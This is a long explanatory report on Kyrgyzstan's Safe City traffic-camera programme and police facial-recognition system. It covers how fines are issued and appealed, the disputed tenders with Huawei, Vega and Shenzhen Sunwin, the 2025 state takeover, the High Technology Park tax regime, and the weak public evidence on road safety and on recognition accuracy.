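# Bishkek's Safe City cameras and the surveillance debate in Kyrgyzstan

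## What Safe City is and how its traffic cameras produce fines

Safe City is a Kyrgyz government programme of roadside cameras that record traffic violations automatically. A camera photographs the vehicle, software reads its number plate, and the registered owner receives a fine. The programme began in February 2019 at ten junctions in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, and has since spread to the main highways. UNECE's *Smart Sustainable Cities Profile* (2021), a United Nations study of Bishkek, describes the city as the testing ground for most of the government's pilot projects. Safe City is one of these pilots and belongs to a wider plan for digital city services called Smart City.

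Bishkek has a second camera network, which people often confuse with the traffic cameras. The police monitor it from a command centre that opened on 31 October 2019. Facial recognition software there compares passers-by with a watchlist of stored faces, such as those of wanted persons, and alerts an officer when it finds a match. The traffic system uses number plates to issue fines.

The authorities cause some of the confusion themselves, because officials also use the name Safe City loosely for the police cameras and detectives request recordings from the traffic cameras. *How Road Conditions in Bishkek Have Changed*, a 2021 overview by the Central Asian Bureau for Analytical Reporting (CABAR), reported 1,992 such requests since the start of the project. The traffic police told CABAR that they had helped with 75 per cent of them. Since 2025 the Interior Ministry has been joining the two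 systems in a national project called Safe Country. In June 2026 a traffic police notice in K-News' *ГУОБДД* (2026) warned scooter and moped riders that the new system's cameras can recognise faces.

The main dates are these:

- 2018: The government signs a Smart City agreement with the Chinese company Huawei in January. In the same year the State Committee for Information Technologies and Communications auctions the first stage of Safe City, and Vega, a Russian state-linked radio engineering corporation, makes the lowest bid.
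- 2019: The first cameras go live on 12 February, notices of fines go out from 4 March, and installation ends on 12 May, by the dates in 24.kg's *Safe City* report of May 2019 (24.kg is a Bishkek news agency). The Chinese company Shenzhen Sunwin wins the second stage.
- 2022: The second stage is due to end on 10 March.
- 2025: The Interior Ministry announces Safe Country.
- 2026: The ministry tests average-speed control in January. In September the interior minister, Ulan Niyazbekov, counts more than 10,000 security cameras nationwide and promises 20,000 by the end of the year, according to Haberler's *Kırgızistan İçişleri Bakanı, kameraları yıl sonuna kadar 20 bine çıkaracak* (2026).

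The minister's total is a poor measure of traffic enforcement, which officials count in camera complexes, each an installed unit of cameras, plate reader and software. The first stage had 110 complexes: 42 in Bishkek, 48 on the highways of the surrounding Chui region and 20 mobile units. The planned second stage was larger, with 266 fixed and 40 mobile points across every region. 24.kg's *All traffic violation cameras in Kyrgyzstan to be operational by year-end* (2025) reports that by 2025 the traffic police had also installed 16 newer complexes on the road from Bishkek to Naryn and the Chinese border at Torugart.

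The State Committee managed the contract at first, and the Ministry of Digital Development later took it over. The Interior Ministry issues the fines through its traffic police, the Main Directorate for Road Traffic Safety.

### From photograph to fine

The following procedure comes from the Kyrgyz Republic's *Кодекс Кыргызской Республики о правонарушениях* (2021), or Code of Offences, as parliament had amended it by August 2025.

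Each camera installation must have a measurement certificate and a link to the police database, and the police may use it only where road signs warn drivers. The original cameras detected seven kinds of violation, including speeding, running a red light, crossing the stop line on red and failing to yield at a pedestrian crossing. The installation sends images in real time to the database, which matches the plate to a registered owner and drafts an order against that person. An official then approves the order with an electronic signature. Nobody fills in the report that an officer would write at the roadside, and the owner takes no part in the decision.

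The police then have three days to send the order by registered post, e-mail, text message or the state services portal. The owner has thirty calendar days to pay, and for most traffic offences, paying within that time reduces the fine by 70 per cent. The Code sets fines in units of 100 soms, a little over one US dollar, which gives the following amounts.

| Violation | Full fine (soms) | Paid within 30 days (soms) |
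|---|---|---|
| Speeding by more than 10 and up to 20 km/h | 1,000 | 300 |
| Speeding by more than 20 and up to 40 km/h | 3,000 | 900 |
| Speeding by more than 40 and up to 60 km/h | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Speeding by more than 60 km/h | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Crossing the stop line on red | 1,000 | 300 |
| Running a red light | 5,500 | 1,650 |
| Illegal overtaking in the oncoming lane | 15,000 | 4,500 |

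Since the discount period and the payment deadline coincide, the full fine is in practice the price of paying late. It is nearly the only such price. A late penalty of 1 per cent a day still applies to many other offences, but a law of February 2024 abolished it for ordinary traffic fines. The budget figures in Akchabar's *Motorists received “letters of happiness” worth 1.3 billion KGS* (2025) fit this: drivers paid 15.1 million soms in penalties in 2024, and by 2025 the item had disappeared. ("Letters of happiness" is the drivers' name for the notices.)

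If an owner still does not pay, the police can send the order to a bailiff for forced collection, normally within three years. They can also take a driver off the road and impound the car when an overdue traffic fine exceeds 3,000 soms.

### Where it goes wrong, and how to appeal

Because a camera identifies a plate rather than a driver, the Code makes the owner liable, whoever was driving. It exempts the owner only if the car had left his or her possession through someone else's unlawful act, such as theft.

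That rule caused trouble from the first day, because many Kyrgyz drivers had sold their cars without re-registering them. They gave the buyer a power of attorney instead, which cost 700 to 1,500 soms, while registration cost 2,500 to 6,500. Such a sale is not theft, so the exemption does not apply. 24.kg's *Safe City project. Violators receive first notifications of fines* described an early recipient, shown in a police video, who had sold her car this way and paid the fine anyway. CABAR's *What to Do with Other People’s “Safe City” Fines?* followed Maxim Savelyev, a Bishkek man who kept receiving fines for a Mercedes he had sold years before. He could not find its current driver and had to ask a court to order the car's return. The government had offered cheap re-registration from April to June 2018, and owners re-registered more than 200,000 cars, but many missed the deadline.

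The Code requires stronger proof when the penalty is more than a fine. Drivers who commit certain serious violations three times in a year must retake the theory test, but violations recorded by camera count only if the police establish who was driving.

If a plate is misread or copied, the fine goes to an innocent owner, and a false plate can hide the real driver for a long time. In August 2026, K-News' *В Иссык-Кульской области выявили водителя* (2026) reported that new complexes in the Issyk-Kul region had caught a man who was driving on a false plate and had more than one million soms in unpaid fines. The Kyrgyz register holds no owner for foreign cars, so their violations stay in the database until an officer stops the car. Whoever is driving then gets the report and may not drive on until the matter is settled.

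An owner who disputes an order has ten days from its delivery to object to the police, in person, by post or online, or to complain to the district court. Either step suspends the fine. The court must rule within ten days and can only uphold or cancel the order. A further appeal is possible. If the order is cancelled, an owner who has already paid gets a refund. An owner who loses has fifteen days to pay, but under the Code the discount period starts when the owner receives the original order, so an owner may lose the 70 per cent discount if the dispute is long.

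### Who pays for the cameras

The Interior Ministry wanted to fund Safe City from fines as early as 2014. According to ru-bezh.ru's *Kyrgyzstan Authorities Plan on Installing Video Surveillance Systems* (2014), the budget law then barred the ministry from collecting the money in a special account. Under the arrangement auctioned in 2018, fines fund the project through a contractor, which buys, installs and maintains the cameras with its own money and receives a fixed sum from each fine that a driver pays. The Ministry of Digital Development told CABAR that the state had allocated no funds to the project.

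The arrangement moves risk to the contractor. When rioters in Bishkek broke at least 34 cameras, Vega put its losses at 4 million soms, and the State Committee told 24.kg that Vega had to restore the equipment at its own expense. At 211 soms per fine, Vega would need about 19,000 paid fines to earn that back. The arrangement also gives Vega a financial interest in drivers breaking the rules, because it would lose its income if they stopped. The main safeguard is the official's signature on each order.

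The bids show what volume of fines the planners had in mind. 24.kg's *Safe City. How much will the state pay for a violation?* gives Vega's offer for each of two lots as a total and as a price per paid fine:

- first lot: 1.125 billion soms ÷ 211 soms ≈ 5.33 million paid fines
- second lot: 1.195 billion soms ÷ 224 soms ≈ 5.33 million paid fines

The rival consortium of Information Systems Security and Kyrgyztelecom bid 1.139 billion soms at 214 soms per fine and 1.201 billion at 225, which again works out to about 5.3 million fines. The match across four bids suggests that the organisers fixed the number of fines and the companies competed only on price.

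Actual payments were far lower. The deputy minister of digital development, Asel Kenenbaeva, said in 24.kg's *Safe City* report of autumn 2021 that the cameras had recorded about 2 million violations and that drivers had paid at least 66 per cent of the fines. That is about 1.3 million paid fines in two and a half years, a quarter of the volume for one lot and an eighth of that for both. The true figure is probably lower, because not every recorded violation becomes a fine. In the first weeks, the police drew up only 14,365 reports from 39,793 violations.

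At the pace of those years, reaching the combined total for the two lots would have taken about two decades, so the plan was based on many more paid fines than the first years produced. This does not establish that Vega made a bad bargain, because 24.kg's account of the auction does not give the contract's length or specify whether the total was a forecast, a ceiling or a sum guaranteed by the state. Vega would have borne the shortfall if the total was a ceiling, but the state would have owed the difference if it was a guarantee.

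The rest of each fine went to public bodies. 24.kg's *Safe City. Bishkek City Administration, SCNS, Interior Ministry share profit* reported that an early draft gave Vega 211 soms of a 1,000-som fine and divided the other 789 among the city, the Interior Ministry and the State Committee for National Security. By 2021, according to CABAR, about 25 per cent of the money from fines went to the city and other local governments, about 15 per cent to the traffic police, 5 per cent to the Ministry of Transport and 5 per cent to the security committee, which kept the backup data centre. Vega took its fixed sum, and the remainder went to the general budget, where part of it paid for ambulances. The present Code contains no percentages. Under it, fines go to the national and local budgets, and the Cabinet decides how much agencies may keep for equipment and for rewarding their staff, so the people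 who enforce the fines can benefit from them.

### Revenue

Drivers paid about 1.8 billion soms in fines between the launch and autumn 2021. In 2025 they paid 1,658.7 million, according to Akchabar's *Safe City* (2026). They paid over 990 million from January to May 2026, up from 510.3 million in the same months of 2025, according to Finance Ministry data in Akchabar's *Revenue from ‘Safe City’ fines over five months has approached 1 billion* (2026).

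Akchabar suggests that the police may be detecting more violations and collecting more of the fines. Either would raise revenue without any change in how people drive, so the increase in revenue is not evidence of worse driving. CABAR reported that drivers had paid 72 per cent of the fines from March 2019 but only 14 per cent of those from August, and took this as a sign of growing refusal to pay. A simpler explanation is that drivers had had less time to pay the August fines. The overall payment rate of 66 per cent two years later supports this explanation.

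### Road safety

The interior minister at the time, Kashkar Dzhunushaliev, made the earliest claim of success a month after the launch. He said that violations had fallen by 37.5 per cent and injuries by 44.4 per cent, according to 24.kg's *Safe City* report of March 2019. One month of data from a programme that had started at ten junctions is weak evidence, and accidents in 2019 as a whole were the highest of the five years that CABAR examined. They declined afterwards, but the pandemic began in 2020 and kept people at home.

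A comparison within Bishkek is more telling. Violations fell by half at junctions with cameras but did not change elsewhere, according to police statistics that Chinara Kasmambetova, who directs a road safety association, cited to CABAR. This is good evidence that drivers respond to a camera, but it also suggests that they do so only where they know there is one. The statistics cover violations, so they don't show whether crashes also fell.

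Average-speed control is meant to catch drivers who slow down only for the cameras. Two cameras record when a car enters and leaves a stretch of road, and the system divides the distance by the time. On a 10-kilometre stretch with a limit of 90 km/h, a lawful trip takes at least six minutes and forty seconds. A driver who takes five minutes has averaged 120 km/h. mts.kg's *In Kyrgyzstan, average speed control is being introduced on the roads* reported that a test between Bishkek and Tokmok had caught 7,406 cases of speeding, though the deputy interior minister did not say over what period. He also attributed about 70 per cent of all accidents to speed.

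Kwan (2026), in *Kyrgyzstan Road Safety Plan Proposed After 900 Traffic Deaths in 2025*, reports 8,456 accidents nationwide that year and 900 deaths, 298 of them from speeding. Accidents rose by 18.8 per cent on the year before and deaths by 21.1 per cent, which implies about 740 deaths in 2024. Fine revenue rose steeply over the same period. The cameras did not bring deaths down nationwide, but deaths might have risen further without them. Traffic volume and road conditions also affect the number of deaths, and most roads have no camera.

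The fall in accidents reported for 2026 calls for the same caution. At the end of June a traffic police lawyer said in Vecherniy Bishkek's *В Бишкеке количество ДТП уменьшилось на 66%* that accidents so far that year had fallen by 40 per cent nationwide, to just over 1,800, and by 66 per cent in Bishkek. He credited the fall partly to cameras and partly to round-the-clock police work. The authorities had also suspended private driving schools in January. His numbers imply about 3,000 accidents in the same part of 2025, little more than a third of that year's total. Either the second half of 2025 was much worse than the first, or the two counts include different things.

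A better test is possible because the cameras were installed in stages. Each complex went live on a known date, so the police could compare crashes there before and after that date with crashes at similar places that had no camera yet.

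## The contracts, the state takeover and the tax regime for software firms

In 2018 and 2019 the Kyrgyz government chose three suppliers in turn for its traffic cameras: Huawei by agreement, Vega by auction and Shenzhen Sunwin by tender. The Huawei agreement never took effect. Vega built what it had promised, but in 2025 officials still described Sunwin's much larger stage as planned. By then state bodies had taken over the system.

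### The Huawei agreement

The agreement of 11 January 2018 was worth $60 million. Huawei would design, supply, build, operate and maintain a camera system in Bishkek, in the southern city of Osh and on three roads out of the capital, according to 24.kg's *Government of Kyrgyzstan signs agreement on Smart City with Huawei company*. The company also had to comply with Kyrgyz law on personal data and cyber security.

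The state would have paid nothing at the start. Kamila Aliyeva of AzerNews quoted Prime Minister Sapar Isakov as saying that a consortium of investors would equip 70 junctions. The government would then repay them in equal shares over five years, or $12 million a year, and keep all the money from fines. This would have put the risk on the taxpayer, because the government would have owed the instalments however few fines drivers paid. Vega, by contrast, later had to earn its money from paid fines.

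Neither account of the signing mentions a tender or a competing bid. According to Isakov, the state was to have contributed 15 per cent of the investment, or $9 million, but the government concluded that procurement law would make this difficult and looked for another company to put up the money. Private finance thus seems to have allowed the project to avoid a procurement procedure, although the state would eventually have paid for it.

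The government withdrew within months. According to 24.kg's *Government of Kyrgyzstan withdraws from Smart City agreement*, its press service said that the consortium had missed a deadline, submitted a substandard feasibility study and failed to meet many technical requirements. The two sides also disagreed over terms that would have limited the project's later development. Esen Momunkulov, who directed the state investment agency, blamed delays by the co-investors. The government expected no legal or financial consequences because the agreement had not yet entered into force. The report gives only the government's side and contains no reply from Huawei. The government said that it would carry out the project itself, with help from donors and business, but another foreign company won the work before the end of the year.

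### The disputed auction of 2018

Three companies took part in the repeated auction, according to 24.kg's *Russian Vega company becomes winner of auction for Safe City project*: Vega, the mobile operator Alfa Telecom, and Information Systems Security, in partnership with Kyrgyztelecom. The starting price for the two lots together was 2.553 billion soms. Vega offered 2.32 billion, and the head of the State Committee, Bakyt Sharshembiev, put the saving at 230 million in 24.kg's *Safe City. Date of project implementation not set yet*. The Kyrgyztelecom consortium asked for 2.34 billion, less than 1 per cent more than Vega. With prices that close, the contract depended on whether Vega was qualified to bid.

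Information Systems Security complained to the Complaints Commission, an interdepartmental body that reviews public procurement, that Vega had no confirmed experience from the past three years in recording traffic violations. The commission accepted part of the complaint and annulled the award. According to 24.kg's *Safe City at failure risk. Complaints Commission makes decision*, the commission found that Vega had not substantiated the contracts named in its letters of guarantee and lacked the required $9 million of experience. Vega had withheld the contracts, saying they were state defence orders.

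Vega's commercial director, Sergei Kalmykov, had insisted in 24.kg's *Winner of auction tells about implementation of Safe City project* that the corporation had the experience, pointing to its work in radio engineering since 1944. He said that its camera system had passed certification and tests in many Russian regions. Vega is a defence manufacturer and may well be unable to publish its contracts, but secret military orders are unlikely to have given it experience with traffic fines. Kalmykov also said that Vega had developed the system only in 2016, which left about two years to accumulate $9 million of relevant work.

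The State Committee challenged the commission's decision in court. The Bishkek Interdistrict Court found for the committee, which then signed the contract with Vega, according to 24.kg's *State Communications Committee signs agreement with Vega on Safe City project*. 24.kg does not give the court's reasons. The judges may have accepted Vega's evidence, or only objected to how the commission reached its decision. Under the contract, Vega paid a guarantee of more than $3 million, 10 per cent of the contract's value, and promised the first installations within 90 days.

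Vega delivered the cameras despite the doubts about its experience. Some missed their start date of 12 March 2019 because certificates were late, the State Committee told 24.kg in *Cameras within 2nd phase of Safe City project not work*. But the auction had called for cameras at 38 junctions and 52 other fixed posts, a total of 90, and 24.kg reported the same number of fixed complexes in 2025.

### The second stage

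The State Committee ran the next tender in two steps. It first judged the companies' qualifications and technical proposals, then gave those that passed 21 days to submit a price, and the lowest would win. According to 24.kg's *Safe City project*, four companies applied and three submitted prices. The work covered 306 sites, nearly three times as many as the project's first stage. 24.kg published the bids and later reported the committee's decision.

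| Bidder | Bid (billion soms) | Per planned site (million soms) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen Sunwin | 2.65 | 8.7 | Won |
| Vega | 4.80 | 15.7 | Rejected: no certificates showing that it was free of tax and Social Fund debts |
| Information Systems Security | 5.07 | 16.6 | Second place |

The missing certificates did not decide the outcome, since Sunwin's bid was 2.15 billion soms below Vega's. It was less clear whether Sunwin could do the work at that price. Its vice president, Ning Chun Yi, said in 24.kg's *Shenzhen Sunwin ready to implement second phase of Safe City project* that the company had done similar projects in more than 20 cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, and had paid an $850,000 deposit. A lawyer, Tatyana Karyzhinskaya, put its stock market value at $800 million. A company of that size could have absorbed a loss on the contract, but that does not explain how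 it could equip a site for about half its competitors' price.

Prices may have had room to fall. Vega's first contract works out at 21 million soms per complex, and its second bid was already a quarter lower per complex. A larger order usually costs less per unit, and the two stages may also have differed in equipment.

The committee had planned to equip all 306 sites in 2020, but that December city officials and Sunwin's staff were still inspecting more than 40 Bishkek junctions where the company was to install supports and cameras (Orlova, 2020). By mid-2021 work had reached six junctions in Tokmok, a town east of Bishkek. 24.kg's *New Safe City cameras to be installed in Bishkek and Tokmak cities* describes 24 supports there, each with one camera for violations, one for traffic flow and one for a general view. The pandemic may account for part of the delay.

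The stage was then due to end on 10 March 2022 but apparently did not. In 2025 Zhanybek uulu Ulan, head of the traffic police's information technology division, counted the first-stage complexes in operation but described the 306 second-stage sites only as planned, in 24.kg's *Photo, video traffic violation recording system expanded in Bishkek and regions*. He may have been repeating the original terms. Still, the police have their newer complexes on the road to Naryn and Torugart, one of the highways the State Committee had listed to 24.kg for the second stage. The 2025 reports do not mention whether Sunwin's contract was completed or cancelled, or how many of its cameras were ever used to issue fines.

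### The case against the digital minister

The delay led to a criminal case. In May 2021 the State Committee for National Security arrested Azamat Dyikanbaev, the minister of digital development and a deputy head of the cabinet, on suspicion of extortion. The case began with a complaint from a representative of the foreign company building the second stage, according to 24.kg's *Azamat Dyikanbaev relieved of post of Deputy Chairman of Cabinet of Ministers*. Investigators believed he had demanded 2.6 million soms, about a thousandth of Sunwin's bid, to extend the deadline. President Sadyr Japarov dismissed him while he was in detention.

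The authorities closed the case in February 2022. 24.kg's *Ex-Digital Development Minister released on his own recognizance* reports the closure but not the grounds. No conviction followed, so the accusation remains unproved, but the closure does not show that the company invented it. It is also not known whether the extension to 2022 was connected to the alleged demand.

In 2024 Dyikanbaev was in custody again. The Interior Ministry accused him of laundering money while he headed the customs service's information technology department, then released him on his own recognizance. His lawyer expected the case to collapse. The case has no reported connection with Safe City.

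### The state as operator

Vega's contracts expired on 17 September 2024, according to the Interior Ministry's statement in AKIpress' *Safe City cameras continue to work* (2024), and the cameras stayed on. The contracts ended about five and a half years after the first fines, but at the early pace of payment, reaching the planned number of paid fines would have taken about two decades.

Two cabinet resolutions in 2025 then moved the project away from the Ministry of Digital Development and closer to the president. The first, on 15 April, replaced the ministry's state enterprise, Infocom, with Kyzmat, an institution under the Presidential Affairs Department. It also made the Interior Ministry the coordinating body and changed the rules on the use of fines, according to 24.kg's *Kyzmat state institution to replace Infocom in Safe City project* (2025). *Smart City project now managed by Kyrgyztelecom*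 (Aigyrov, 2025) reported in September that the second resolution had transferred the management and operation of the cameras to Kyrgyztelecom, the national telephone company. Kyrgyztelecom and other authorised bodies may now install, maintain and run the equipment under the oversight of the presidential administration.

The project was growing at the same time. In 24.kg's *Interior Ministry expands digital control*, the interior minister described Safe Country as a large-scale continuation of Safe City that would also cover streets, tourist areas, schools and kindergartens. The choice of operator therefore affects much more than traffic fines.

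Neither report on the 2025 resolutions mentions a tender. In 2018 auditors examined the award before the government made it final, and a losing bidder could challenge it before a commission that was willing to annul it. When the cabinet names an operator by resolution, there is no losing bidder with the same reason to complain. Kyrgyztelecom, which belonged to the consortium that Vega narrowly underbid in 2018, received the network in 2025, apparently without bidding.

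Supervision has become less independent too. According to Kyrgyztelecom's website, kt.kg, shareholder functions for the state's stake in the company were transferred to the presidential administration. The administration therefore both oversees the camera operator and represents its state shareholder. An outside audit could make up for this. Aigyrov mentions that the September resolution establishes accountability for the work, but not that it requires an independent audit or the publication of accounts.

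There are still reasonable arguments for the takeover. A state company does not need to recover a private investment from fines, and a domestic operator makes the police less dependent on a foreign contractor. Whether the state saves money depends on how much Kyrgyztelecom receives for its work, a figure that appears in neither report.

The earlier period was not very open either. The tenders covered only the traffic cameras. CEIEC, the Chinese state company, supplied the police command centre under a 2019 agreement that Human Rights Watch (2019) criticised for its lack of transparency. Scrutiny by journalists has also become riskier. In September 2025, a court sentenced two camera operators who had worked for the investigative outlet Kloop to five years in prison, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kyrgyzstan sentences 2 Kloop journalists to 5 years in jail* (2025).

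### The High Technology Park

Both tender winners were foreign. Kyrgyzstan's main policy for its own software firms is a tax regime called the High Technology Park, based on a law of 8 July 2011. The park is a legal status rather than a campus, so a resident firm can work anywhere in the country.

A resident of the park must earn at least 90 per cent of its income from software development, exports of information technology or call centres, according to *Taxation in Kyrgyzstan*, a summary by the law firm REVERA. A year after final registration, at least 80 per cent must come from exports. The park's director, Chubak Temirov, said in Global CIO's *Tax Incentives for IT Companies* that newcomers have 18 months to reach that level; he was probably including the six months before final registration.

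Residents pay a fee to the park in place of the main business taxes. They also pay lower social contributions. Employers ordinarily contribute 17.25 per cent of pay and employees 10 per cent, according to PwC's *Other taxes*, whereas a resident's contribution is based on the national average wage and does not vary with what its staff earn.

| Payment | Ordinary rate | Park resident |
|---|---|---|
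| Profit tax | 10% | 0% |
| Value added tax (VAT) | 12% | 0% |
| Sales tax | 1–5% | 0% |
| Employees' income tax | 10% | 5% |
| Social contributions | 27.25% of pay | 12% of the national average wage |
| Fee to the park | None | 1% of revenue |

The High Technology Park of the Kyrgyz Republic (2026) illustrates the difference with a firm of five employees that earns 1 million soms, spends 40,000 on rent and pays its staff 327,375 after deductions. Inside the park, the firm pays 31,081 soms in income tax and social contributions and a fee of 10,000, leaving a profit of 591,544. Outside it, the firm pays 172,625 soms in charges on wages and 206,000 in the three business taxes, leaving a profit of 254,000.

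This comparison overstates the park's advantage because it applies VAT to all of the outside firm's sales. REVERA reports a zero rate for exported goods. If the same rate applies to exported services, a firm that sells 80 per cent of its work abroad would owe 24,000 soms in VAT instead of 120,000. The park's advantage would then shrink from about 338,000 soms to about 242,000.

The High Technology Park's tax regime was due to expire in 2026, but Kwan's *Kyrgyzstan’s High Technology Park Confirms Indefinite Preferential Tax Regime* (2024) reported that amendments signed in November 2024 made it permanent. It now competes with the Creative Industries Park, which also admits software and AI firms. Residents of that park have paid no unified tax since August 2026, and the law described in Akchabar's *Kyrgyzstan Will Grant a Five-Year Tax Exemption to AI Developers* (2026) exempts them for five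 years. The Creative Industries Park had no export condition when the British Council's *Less fear, More love!* compared the two regimes in 2024, so it may suit firms that sell mainly within Kyrgyzstan.

There is no documented link between the High Technology Park and Safe City. The official note to the bill that made the regime permanent lists no camera suppliers, but it names only nine of the 350 residents the park had at the time. The export rule allows domestic state contracts worth up to a fifth of a resident's income. A contract the size of Safe City's second stage would be unlikely to fit within that limit, because a resident earning 2.65 billion soms from it would need at least 10.6 billion soms in exports over the same period. All 463 residents together exported 16.3 billion soms' worth in 2025, according to Kabar's *High-Tech Park residents' revenue reaches 17 bln soms in 2025*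 (2026).

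## Facial recognition and the police command centres

The Kyrgyz government wanted facial recognition in Bishkek as early as 2018, when it still expected Huawei to build the city's cameras. Prime Minister Sapar Isakov said an officer would enter a suspect's photo and the system would search the city for that person, according to 24.kg's *Smart City in Kyrgyzstan. Cameras to recognize faces*. He planned a control room for 20 people from the Interior Ministry, the Ministry of Emergency Situations and the State Committee for National Security.

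### From a face to an arrest

The Interior Ministry has described its system only in outline, but facial recognition of this kind generally works as follows:

1. A camera films people in a public place.
2. Software finds the faces in each image. It may miss faces that are small, dark or turned away.
3. The software converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two pictures of the same person.
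4. It compares this template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
5. If a score exceeds a set threshold, an alert appears in the command centre.
6. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to send a patrol, which can check the person's documents.

A low threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers who resemble them. In neighbouring Tajikistan, an official said in 2019 that the police would receive an alert if someone looked "25 percent like a wanted person", according to Yau, a researcher at the OSCE Academy in Bishkek writing for the news site Eurasianet. A similarity score is not a probability, so this does not mean three in four alerts were wrong. The Kyrgyz police have not disclosed their own threshold.

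Cameras in Bishkek recorded a woman whom Russia had wanted for about a year for illegally crossing its border, and the police detained her in March 2024 and handed her over, according to *Woman wanted in Russia detained in Bishkek* (Niyazbekova, 2024).

Almaz Batyrbaev, a deputy head of the ministry's Public Security Service, said in 24.kg's *AI integration in surveillance cameras speeds up police work* that the system does not track all passers-by and recognises only people officially wanted by the ministry or Interpol. But the software must make a template of every face before it can tell whether the person is wanted.

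In November 2022 the police also used the system's facial recognition to trace a murder suspect's movements around Bishkek, according to 24.kg's *Facial recognition system helps to solve murder in Bishkek*. If they added him to the watchlist after the killing, the cameras could have tracked him from then on. To find out where he had been earlier, they would have had to search recordings of everyone who had passed the cameras. The ministry did not say which they did.

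### The agreement with CEIEC

Prime Minister Mukhammedkaly Abylgaziev signed the order for cooperation with CEIEC on 4 March 2019. In late August, the Interior Ministry said the company would deliver and install the equipment, set it up in the command centre and give advice, all at no cost to the state budget, according to *Interior Ministry of Kyrgyzstan cooperates with Chinese company CEIEC* (Podolskaya, 2019). CEIEC, a defence company, was under United States sanctions at the time, according to *China’s surveillance state has eyes on Central Asia* (AKIpress, 2019).

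It is less clear who did pay. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyz Police Embrace Chinese Face-Recognition Technology* reported that China had provided the equipment for free, and Human Rights Watch wrote that CEIEC had paid for the centre at least in part. But two days before the opening, the ministry told Osmonalieva (2019) that 60 facial recognition cameras had been "purchased". The ministry may have used the word loosely, or someone may have bought the cameras with money from outside the budget. The agreement would settle the matter, but the government did not publish its terms.

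The free equipment also has running costs. The agreement, as the ministry described it, covers delivery and installation, but leaves open who pays for repairs, new software and the many cameras the police have added since. EUCAM's early 2020 commentary *Right to Privacy in Kyrgyzstan* noted that the public did not know where the cameras were or whether CEIEC had any role beyond supplying hardware.

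### The command centre and the traffic cameras

President Sooronbay Jeenbekov opened the command centre on 31 October 2019. The ministry wanted it to handle facial recognition, public safety, road safety and calls from citizens.

In early 2020 the prime minister repeated that the city had at least 60 facial recognition cameras, according to 24.kg's *At least 60 face recognition cameras installed in Bishkek*. The next year Azamat Batyrbaev, then a deputy head of the police's Public Security Service, told the ministry's public council that only 20 of the 60 cameras recognised faces, while 20 were ordinary and 20 were panoramic, as 24.kg reported. The government had apparently been counting every camera in the purchase as a facial recognition camera.

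He also said that the centre could view 319 Safe City cameras at 38 junctions in Bishkek. That was more than five times the number of its own cameras in the capital, so most of the video available to its staff there came from the traffic network that Vega had built. His count of 20 suggests that they watched this video without automatic face matching. Face matching could be added without new cameras, because recognition software can run on a central server and process any video that is sharp enough.

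The ministry has since opened a national Operational Control Centre, which was counting solved crimes by October 2021, and a situation centre in every region.

### False alerts

Even accurate software can produce more false alerts than true ones, because very few passers-by are wanted. The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe the Bishkek system. Suppose the cameras record 100,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000:

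100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 false alerts a day

If five wanted people also pass the cameras that day and the software recognises four of them, the centre receives 14 alerts, ten of them false. If only one wanted person passes in a week, the officers must find one true alert among about 70 false ones. The system therefore depends on officers checking the pictures, which becomes harder to do carefully as false alerts accumulate.

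Facial recognition led to few detentions at first. The police reported 55 between the opening and Batyrbaev's report in 2021, or about one every week or two. At ten false alerts a day, the system would have produced roughly a hundred false alerts for each detention.

A longer watchlist makes false matches more likely because the software compares each face with more templates. In June 2023 the ministry loaded data on people wanted across the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Russia alone supplied more than 85,000 names, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan launches system of identification of persons wanted in CIS*. Kyrgyzstan's own list is much shorter. The Prosecutor General's Office counted 4,192 criminal suspects still at large in 2025, according to 24.kg's *More than 4,000 criminal suspects remain at large in Kyrgyzstan*. If the earlier watchlist was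 about that long and every new entry had a usable photo, the list grew about 21-fold. With the same threshold, the ten false alerts in the illustration would become about 210.

The police could raise the threshold to compensate, but they would then miss more wanted people. It is not known whether they did so. In its reported statements since 2019, the ministry has not given an accuracy rate or a count of false alerts, or named the company that wrote the recognition software. CEIEC supplied the first equipment, but it may have used another firm's software. The only official comment on quality came from Akylbek Japarov, the head of the cabinet. 24.kg's *Akylbek Japarov visits Operational Control Center of Interior Ministry* reports that he visited the national centre in early 2022 and said the software needed improvement. He did not say what was wrong with it.

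The ministry came closest to publishing a test result when it reported on the first ten days of the enlarged watchlist. Cameras identified 57 people, and the police checked and registered them but detained only four. The other 53 may still have been correct matches, because most of the 57 were Kyrgyz citizens and many states do not extradite their own citizens. RFE/RL's *Russia's Net Tightens Around Dissidents Sheltering In Kyrgyzstan* reported that three of the four detainees were believed to be Russian political activists. The ministry did not say how many people the software flagged by mistake during those ten days, which is the number needed to judge its accuracy.

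### What the police count as success

The reported number of detentions has risen steeply from 55 in the first period. Police made more than 800 in 2023 alone, according to 24.kg's *More than 800 criminals found in Kyrgyzstan using video cameras in 2023*. Around September 2025, Almaz Batyrbaev put the total since the system's launch at over 3,000 in 24.kg's *Interior Ministry*.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The 55 were people the Bishkek centre identified by facial recognition. For 2023 the ministry credited "cameras" across the country, and only a little over 100 of about 3,000 cameras were then connected to the facial recognition system. Officers watching ordinary video may have found some of the 800, but VOA's *Kremlin moves to silence Russia war critics in Central Asia* (2024) attributed all of these arrests to facial recognition. The increase to 3,000 reflects some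 mixture of more cameras, a longer watchlist and a looser definition.

The figures for crimes vary even more. The 849 cases that the Bishkek centre reported for part of 2021 included misdemeanours and administrative violations, so the figure is not a count of solved crimes. 24.kg's *1995 crimes solved in Kyrgyzstan with help of surveillance cameras* reports the national centre's claim of 1,995 "crimes and offenses" between October 2021 and the spring of 2022, or about 15 for each of its 136 connected cameras. The ministry reported that cameras helped to detect 3,431 crimes and incidents in 2022 and to solve about 3,000 crimes in 2023. These two totals are not directly comparable, because an operator can detect a fight by seeing it on a screen, but solving a crime requires finding out who did it.

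In 2025 Batyrbaev said that cameras had helped solve over 3,000 crimes, but he did not say over what period. If the earlier figures are right, this is very unlikely to be the total since 2019, because those for 2022 and 2023 alone add up to more than 6,000. According to 24.kg's *More than 6,000 offenses detected by public security cameras in 2025*, he reported more than 6,000 detected offences for 2025 as a whole.

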